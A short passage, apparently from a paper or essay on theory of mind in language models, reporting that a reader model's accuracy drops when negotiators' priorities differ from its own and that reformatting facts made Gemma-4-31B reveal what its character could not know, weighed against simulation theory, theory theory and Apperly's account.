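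In the experiments with points sheets, the reader model scored 66.6% with negotiators who shared its priorities and 51.6% with negotiators who had the opposite ones. Nobody would have expected that drop from the first score alone. To predict it, a tester has to know that the system's own preferences affect its answers, but doesn't need to know whether they do so through a failed quarantine or through an assumption that everyone wants the same things.

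Zhang's results also favour Apperly because neither simulation theory nor theory theory gives any reason to expect that rearranging the same facts would make Gemma-4-31B reveal what its character couldn't hear. A test could have found this effect only by varying the format.
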